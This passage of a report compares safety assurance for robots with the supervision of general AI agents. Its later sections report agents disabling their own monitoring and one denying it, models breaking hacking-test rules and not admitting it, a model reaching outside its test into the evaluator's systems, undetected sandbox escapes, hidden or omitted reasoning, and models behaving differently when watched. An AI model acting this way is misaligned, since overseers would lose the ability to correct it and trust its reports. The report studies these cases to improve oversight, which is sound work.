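This is weaker than the original rule in two ways. First, the model checker can't handle explicit times, so "immediately" became "eventually". At half a metre per second, the robot covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 6 centimetres to stop and would hit the obstacle even if the command arrived instantly. Second, as with the waste-store rover, the proof covers only the program's beliefs, so it would hold even if the brakes had failed.

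A second proof covers the program that passes on speed commands. It shows that the program sends zero if it has received a stop request and otherwise forwards the command unchanged. The researchers proved this for a simplified copy written in Dafny, a language designed for proofs, but the robot ran a Python version, so someone still has to check that the two behave alike.

Abeywickrama and colleagues applied model checking to the nuclear robot that slows down and then stops as radiation rises. The model of its safety software has only 209 states, and the checker examined all of them to show that the software can't get stuck. InnoCube's learned controller has 39 continuously varying inputs, so nobody could check it by listing every state. Other methods can prove some properties of neural networks, but those proofs also depend on how accurately the model describes the robot and its surroundings.

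A correct proof can still prove the wrong statement. One of the robot's rules is that warning-level radiation always triggers its slower mode. The formula printed for this rule instead requires every mission to reach, at some point, a state with both warning-level radiation and the slower mode. Most missions in the model never encounter such radiation, so the formula would be false even if the safety software worked perfectly. Bloomfield argues that people who rely on proved software still need to know how its developers dealt with doubts about the properties they chose to prove. Asking someone outside the team to translate each formula back into plain words would catch mistakes like this one.

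### Testing, and how much of it would be enough

Tests should move from simple simulation to detailed simulation, then to the robot's own computer, and finally to the whole robot where failure does little harm. The Astrobee teams practised at a NASA laboratory where the robot floats on a cushion of air above a granite table. There it can move in only two dimensions and turn around one axis, so the first full test of free flight was on the space station.

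Hardware tests find problems that simulation leaves out. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris that had to meet 20 formal requirements. Runtime monitors detected faults that the researchers introduced deliberately, but the physical arm could not meet some requirements that it had seemed to meet in simulation.

Testing alone can show that serious failures are rare only after a very large number of trials. If a controller fails in a proportion p of its missions, the chance of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most p, testers need that chance to be no more than 5%, which gives:

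n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed without a failure | Time at two missions a day |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 weeks |
| More than 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 months |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 years |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 41 years |

If a test plan for the 1-in-1,000 target allows for one failure, the number of missions required rises to about 4,700. By the same formula, InnoCube's seven successful turns on 17 December rule out only failure rates above 35%.

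The formula assumes that every mission has the same chance of failure, that one mission's result doesn't affect another's, and that the tests resemble the real work. It also assumes that the controller stays the same and that somebody notices every failure.

None of these assumptions holds in the field. AUV missions in the same week often share currents and visibility. In the extreme case where each week counts as one independent trial, 2,995 trials would take 57 years. Crews also tend to test in good weather, and sensors wear out. Retraining resets the count to zero unless the developers can show that the old results still apply.

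A large fleet collects trials faster, but the trials are less independent. Fifty haul trucks making 20 trips a day would complete 3,000 trips in three days, all on the same roads and perhaps without any rain. Simulation is faster still, but InnoCube's engineers could have simulated a million turns before the flights without encountering a wheel that took 20 seconds to start.

A monitor can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the controller fails in 1 mission in 100 and the monitor misses 1 failure in 100. If the two are independent, the robot causes harm in about 1 mission in 10,000. Testers could support each figure with 95% confidence by running 299 successful trials of the controller and another 299 of the monitor, deliberately making the controller fail in the monitor's trials. Their confidence in both figures together could be as low as 90%. Testing the whole system to 95% confidence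 would take 29,956 successful missions.

Now suppose that one controller failure in ten comes from a lidar fault that also blinds the monitor. The robot then causes harm in about 11 missions in 10,000 instead of 1. Adding a second sensor to the monitor may therefore improve safety more than years of extra testing.

### Which of the Perseverance planner's tests would still work

The test campaign for Perseverance's onboard planner is a useful comparison because the planner follows written rules. Parjan and Gaines report that the first version met 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests, and that the team found and resolved 57 anomalies. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, give a later count of 182 individual test cases.

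The engineers kept a table linking each requirement to the tests that supported it, and colleagues reviewed the tests before and after each run. They tried out tests in a quick simulator and ran most of the official ones in a detailed simulator that ran several times faster than real time. Tests that needed the rover's type of computer ran on a slower test system, and full rehearsals used a nearly identical rover on Earth.

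| Step in the planner's campaign | Would it work for a learned controller? |
|---|---|
| Link every requirement to tests | Yes, though many requirements would become success rates |
| Prove that each calculation finishes | Yes, and more easily for a simple network |
| Move from quick simulation to a full test rover | Yes |
| Test a few chosen cases of each rule | Only as a first check |
| Replay plans from earlier missions | Partly, with a simulator that responds to the controller |
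| Fix a fault and repeat the test that found it | No, the team would have to repeat the whole set |
| Start with short trials on Mars | Yes, with a monitor and a way back to the old method |

The planner shares a slow computer with other programs, so it was important to prove that its calculation finishes. Its developers replaced a step that searched for an answer with a table lookup, which always takes the same time. This requirement would be easy to meet for InnoCube's network, which performs the same arithmetic for every decision and takes about 38 milliseconds each time.

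Testing a few chosen cases works much less well for a learned controller. In one test, the engineers gave the planner 20 activities and set it to consider 10 at a time, then 5. They had little reason to test 7, because the program counts the same way whatever the limit. A network that holds a vehicle steady in currents of 0.5 and 1 metre per second might still fail at 0.7. Its developers would need to test many randomly chosen cases, with extra ones near the edge of its operating envelope.

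The planner's team dropped this kind of formal random testing because it had real plans from about 500 Martian days. Recordings of old missions would be less useful for testing a learned controller that steers. They contain only what the cameras saw on the original route, so once the new controller turns a different way, they no longer show what it would see. A simulator then has to generate new pictures, and their quality limits how good the test can be.

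Repairs would cause the most extra work. The planner's engineers either corrected the software or gave operators a rule for avoiding the problem. After a correction, they repeated the test that had found the fault, and they reran a large selection of tests on a new release. Retraining a network to fix one failure may cause another elsewhere, so every test has to be rerun. The developers should also keep some tests out of the training data, because a controller trained on its tests may learn to pass them without getting better at the job.

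### Putting the safety case together

The safety case has to connect these results to a claim about a particular robot in a particular place. Nuclear developers have started trying methods for this. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues (2024) review their experience of applying SACE, a method for assuring autonomous systems, to a robotic glovebox with AI that would help prepare and process nuclear material.

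Abeywickrama and colleagues address the more practical problem of keeping the argument up to date. They use probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely different outcomes are from the probability of each step. In their example, the robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move. If it stays out, it has a 2% chance of meeting critical radiation and stopping.

The robot needs four moves to finish its patrol. Assuming that the safety software always reacts before the next move, and that radiation at the last point no longer matters, the chance of finishing is:

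P = (0.99 × 0.98)³ × 0.99 ≈ 0.90

The robot would enter a forbidden zone in about 4% of missions and stop because of radiation in the other 6%. These percentages are only as accurate as the assumed inputs. If the chance of entering a forbidden zone were 3% per move, about 11% of missions would end that way. A company therefore needs field data to support the inputs. They are harder to estimate for a learned navigation system because its error rate may vary from room to room.

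The researchers also wrote a tool that connects the results to the safety case. When an engineer saves a changed property, the tool reruns the model checker and rebuilds that part of the argument, with one claim for each property, linked to its result. This prevents copying mistakes and out-of-date figures. Engineers still have to add the results of the other checks by hand.

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose marking claims that depend on assumptions about the robot's sensors or surroundings, and reopening a claim when a monitor finds that its assumption no longer holds. This part of their framework is still a proposal, and they leave learned components to future work. After retraining a network, a company could likewise reopen every claim that relies on it. The tool can't determine whether the remaining claims are enough, so an engineer who understands the robot should approve each new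 version.

### Hazards nobody foresaw

Runtime monitors protect only against hazards someone thought of. Benjumea and colleagues accept that their approach works only where people can state the safety rules explicitly. Their robot detects obstacles with a flat scan, so it might drive over a hose lying below the scan, and proofs about the 5-centimetre rule would not reveal that hazard.

A monitor can catch a problem without identifying its cause. The engineers still don't know what spoiled Astrobee's first docking attempt, but a simple limit on position error ended it safely. Designers should therefore set limits on results, such as speed, force, heat and distance from people. Each limit covers many causes, which can include new faults that a monitor checking only for known ones would miss.

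A limit on results still depends on the measurement behind it. If Astrobee misjudged its position, as the team suspects, it was fortunate that the error looked large, because a wrong but plausible estimate wouldn't have triggered the switch to the normal controller. That controller also relied on the same estimate to hold the robot still. A separate way of measuring position would have given better protection.

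The response to an alarm can also be a hazard that nobody considered. Farrell and colleagues describe a safety plan for a drone that inspects underground mines and can't simply stop in the air. If the drone loses its signal, it retraces its route and lands. Its developers had to consider collisions on the way back and, at worst, a fire or explosion.

Bloomfield, drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, warns that disasters happen when people dismiss something unprecedented because it doesn't fit their categories. More analysis before launch can reduce this danger but not remove it. Operators therefore need an easy way to report behaviour that seems odd, even when no alarm has sounded, and someone has to compare those reports with the list of hazards. Ten unexplained pauses in the same corridor might be the first sign of a hazard that the monitor's designers left out.

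Physical limits such as a weak motor or a small battery still work against hazards nobody foresaw, which is another reason to start with contained machines. A loaded haul truck on a public road would need much stronger evidence than any of the 2025 demonstrations provided.

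## What carries over to overseeing general AI agents

A general AI agent is software that uses a large AI model and computer tools to carry out open-ended tasks. It might search files, write and run code, and send messages for an hour while the person who gave it the job does something else. Like a robot operator, that person is responsible for work they can't watch closely.

An autonomous underwater vehicle surveying a pipeline has one job, a few ways to move and a safe state that engineers chose before launch. An agent asked to repair a billing system may change a dozen connected programs within minutes, and stopping it halfway could leave some customers' accounts in a new format and the rest in the old one. Most evidence on supervising agents comes from usage records and tests of the models, and seldom from experiments with the methods robot crews use. The case for applying those methods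 to agents therefore rests largely on analogy.

### Knowing what an agent can do

A robot's operating envelope sets numerical limits on conditions such as slope or current. The closest equivalent for an agent is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, but a good score can mislead. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI, compared automated test results with the judgement of people who maintain software projects. It found that these maintainers would have rejected many AI-written changes that passed the tests. They also accepted only 68% of the reference solutions, so METR adjusted for their strictness. METR warns against treating the result as a limit on the agents' ability, because they had one attempt each and better instructions might fix many of the faults.

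A team can learn more from its own records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. When developers adopted AI tools, their output of proposed code changes rose by 44% in codebases started since 2022. In older codebases it rose by 12%, which wasn't statistically significant. These figures measure output rather than reliability, but they suggest that a team should keep separate records for old and new code, much as a mine needs to know how its trucks behave on wet and dry ramps.

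A supervisor's knowledge of an agent also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that from August to December, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, doubled its success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic staff gave it. Over the same period, the average number of times staff stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded, so the doubling is approximate. Still, a supervisor who learned the agent's limits in August would probably have been too cautious by December.

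### Instructions that spread too far

When Perseverance's operators attach a time window to an activity, the planner applies it only to that activity. A general AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language and has to infer which of its actions each one applies to.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October in which OpenAI's agents weakened monitoring. In one, a user had told an agent not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and the agent later treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring so that the result would match a reference version. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents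 Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't rank them among its most severe.

A supervisor could copy the rover team by tying each instruction to a step and listing what must stay the same throughout. This seems worthwhile, but OpenAI doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour, so nobody can be sure clearer wording would have prevented it.

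One advantage agents have over a rover is that they can ask what an instruction means. Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 13% of its stops are to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 35% are to offer a choice between approaches. People most often interrupt it to supply missing technical information or a correction. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking at the right moments. In the two OpenAI cases, one question to the user would probably have been enough.

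Agents need to be told what to do when a task is impossible. Perseverance's planner leaves out any activity that has no valid start time, but a general AI agent may keep looking for a way to complete the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, saw this when it accidentally gave a model a hacking test that could not be solved. The model went outside the test and tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage. Operators can easily tell an agent that "this can't be done" is an acceptable result, but whether that reduces such behaviour needs to be tested.

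### Status reports that the agent doesn't write

Sensors measure a robot's battery charge and temperature independently of the software that picks the route. An agent's progress report is usually written by the same model that did the work. For example, the second OpenAI agent told its user that it hadn't removed the monitoring.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines this weakness more widely, using hacking tasks with rules about which systems and methods were allowed. Every model tested tried to break the rules some of the time without being prompted to. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but either way a supervisor can't rely on a model's own account of what it did.

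The advice to show a measurement with its likely cause also applies to AI agents, but the measurement and the cause should come from different sources. Ordinary software can list the files changed, the tests passed and failed, and any actions the permission system blocked. The agent can then add the likely cause of a failure, labelled as its own explanation.

Unlike an AUV crew, which gets too little data, an agent's supervisor gets far too much. A computer can easily log every action, but an agent that takes ten actions a minute will take 300 between half-hourly reports. Few people will read that many log entries every half-hour, so the software has to pick out the ones that matter, such as a deleted file or a changed test.

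### Reasons an agent writes down

The rover designed for a nuclear waste store records the belief that triggered each decision. An AI agent's written reasoning is a less direct record. The model generates this text before it acts, and the text may affect the action, but it can omit what mattered most. Learned robot controllers that write out their reasons have the same weakness, so the difference is between rule-based and learned software.

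AISI found such omissions in its hacking tests, where models often broke the rules without reasoning about it in writing. One model, Opus 4.7, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules, because it adjusts how much it writes for each action. Sometimes a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. AISI concludes that reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to detect cheating.

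*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes a good argument that hard problems force a model to write its reasoning down. A model does only a limited number of calculation steps for each word, so the paper concludes that a long series of steps, each depending on the last, has to pass through the text. Planning a serious attack would probably take such a series. In line with this, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found across 24 test environments that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length.

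But models now need to write out less of their reasoning than they did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. Its researchers measured which mathematics problems models could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best figure for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their reasoning when told to. AISI gives no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

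An agent's written reasoning is still worth reading because it can reveal a plan to break a rule, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent is behaving properly. In the 2023 experiment with an inspection robot, a fluent account of what happened that didn't explain why made people more confident but no more accurate, and agents can easily produce fluent accounts. A supervisor should ask which instruction, file or test result led to an action, then check the log for it.

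### When a person should step in

Nuclear operators take control at a known point, just before the arm touches something. An agent's supervisor could likewise step in before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic used a model to classify almost a million actions by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. The model could see only individual actions, not the rest of the job.

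The stopping-distance calculation helps little here, because a command that deletes a database takes effect before a person can stop it. The person has to approve it beforehand or have a backup.

By default, Claude Code used to ask permission for each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so one would expect both careful and careless users to approve most of them. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the old experiment with drones, people also knew least about what was happening when they had to approve every action.

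As people gain experience with an agent, they let it run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers, where a turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to watching and stepping in, and it argues against rules that require a person to approve every action.

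That is a plausible reading, though Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people let it run. The company acknowledges that experienced users may simply give it harder jobs that need more correction. The records don't show whether anybody interrupted in time. The median turn also lasts only 45 seconds, so the records are weak evidence about a person who leaves an agent alone overnight.

Robot operators take over for the difficult part of a job, whereas people supervise AI agents less on complex tasks than on simple ones. In Anthropic's data, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex. This is partly because approving each step of a long job is impractical, but it leaves agents with the least supervision where mistakes are hardest to spot.

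People can also check the finished work. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

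The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment, so reviewers hadn't become lazier. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to reverse. That suggests quality didn't drop suddenly, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw that nobody had noticed yet. Mine controllers reach a similar limit when a company gives them more trucks.

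### Limits outside the agent's reach

Companies already put runtime monitors around agents. A sandbox restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. It is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, because engineers have to configure each new ability. Another common safeguard is a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. In Claude Code's auto mode, software does the checking that users used to do. Anthropic reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested, but manual review may be a low standard, since people approve 97% of requests.

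Keeping a monitor independent of the system it oversees is harder with a general AI agent than with a robot. The learned controller on the InnoCube satellite can command only the wheels, so it can't rewrite the module that switches it off. But a coding agent's job is to change software, and its monitor is also software. In both OpenAI cases, the agent's tools could reach the monitoring. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for its models to disable. A supervisor can help by running the monitor under a separate account that the agent has no permission to change.

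AISI has also measured how well monitoring works when it covers only an agent's actions. Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The test was severe because it used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

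The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, 凤凰网科技 reports. A stronger sandbox may therefore make the monitor more effective, because it leaves only the escapes that are easy to notice. This inference rests on one set of simulations. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the strengths and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood, whereas an engineer can measure how often a robot's lidar misses a cone.

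### Widening an agent's freedom in stages

AISI itself has had to halt agents and decide when to start again. In August it reported that agents in a hacking test had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs the tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing.

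A mine that stops its drill rigs after a collision works in much the same way. Perseverance's team went further and agreed on its criteria before anything went wrong. Criteria written after an incident tend to cover only that incident.

Early good behaviour is weaker evidence for an agent than for a robot. A haul truck brakes the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. An agent that behaves well under close supervision may therefore not do so once supervision is relaxed.

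A new version of an agent can also be harder to supervise, whereas updating a truck's software doesn't blur its cameras. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties that let people monitor models had weakened faster than AISI expected in May, when it published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a warning that drew on 25 interviews with experts. It would be sensible to move an agent back a stage whenever its model changes, even if the new model scores better on every benchmark.

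Returning to the earlier level of review may be hard by then. At the company with the doubled workload, managers had set a target for the number of changes but not for how many of them a person should read. At the present volume, reviewers would have to comment on nearly twice as many changes as they do now to get back to commenting on 39% of them. He and his colleagues recommend setting review targets alongside output targets, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review.

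### A ten-hour task set up like a robot mission

Suppose a travel company wants an agent to move its booking system to a new database overnight. The job should take ten hours at ten actions a minute, or 6,000 actions. An engineer who spent five seconds approving each one would need 8 hours and 20 minutes. If 0.8% were irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, 48 actions would need careful thought.

The engineer instead plans the job as a robot crew would.

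| Part of the plan | What the engineer sets | Support from evidence on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | The agent works on a copy of the system with invented customers, and makes only kinds of change it has completed there before | Analogy |
| Constraints | It may change the files on a list. Tests, logs and alerts stay as they are for the whole job. "Not possible" is an acceptable result | Analogy, prompted by real incidents |
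| Status reports | Every 30 minutes, separate software lists changed files, test results and blocked actions. The agent adds likely causes | Tests show that agents' own reports are unreliable. The format is analogy |
| Stop conditions | A changed test, three failures at the same step, or a request for access outside the list | Analogy |
| Independent limits | A separate account enforces the permissions and stop conditions | Partly tested, in simulations where monitors caught some escapes and missed others |
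| Safe state | The last saved version that passed every test | Analogy, using ordinary software practice |
| Review points | Before work starts, before any change to how bookings are stored, and before release | Usage records show experienced people approving less and interrupting more, but not that this is safer |
| Going back | After two unexplained stops, the engineer approves each stage of the work | Analogy |

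At 1:40 a.m., the agent fails for the third time to convert group bookings. The separate software stops it and restores the version saved at 1:10. The report lists 14 failed tests, all for groups of more than nine people, and the agent suggests that the new database limits the size of an entry. The engineer finds the limit in the database's manual, changes the instruction and restarts the job. The stop has delayed the job but harmed nobody, as when a rover halts in front of a rock.

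### Where the plan breaks down

The copy of the booking system contains only what someone remembered to include. For example, an accountant's program that no test covers might read the old database on the last day of each month. The agent could then follow every instruction and pass every test but still break the accounts. Robots also meet hazards that nobody listed, but a limit on speed or force protects against many of them at once. Software has no equivalent quantity to limit. Its tests are the closest protection, and METR's comparison shows how much they can miss.

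Once real customers use the new database, the company no longer has a safe state to return to, because restoring the old version loses every booking made since. If the company takes 200 bookings an hour and finds a fault after six hours, staff have to move 1,200 bookings back by hand. The company could run both databases together for a month, which would also catch the accountant's program, but then every booking has to reach both and someone has to resolve the differences. A crew that recovers its AUV doesn't have this problem, because stopping the vehicle also stops the survey.

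The limits are also set for a single agent. If it hands parts of the job to five helpers that each take ten actions a minute, the helpers alone could take 1,500 actions in the 30 minutes between reports. Stopping one helper would leave the others building on its unfinished work. The engineer would have to set permissions and stop conditions for the whole group, as a mine does when it halts every truck in an area.

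The last review point is the most likely to fail. Suppose the finished change has 6,000 lines and the engineer can carefully read 300 an hour. Reading it all would take 20 hours, twice as long as the agent took to write it. The engineer could read only the parts that store or delete bookings, perhaps 600 lines and two hours' work, but would rely on the agent or another model to find them. Splitting the job into ten smaller ones would make each review manageable but wouldn't reduce the total reading time. A company under pressure to release will be tempted to skip the reading. At the company He and colleagues studied, about a third of the changes had no reviewer other than their author by the end.
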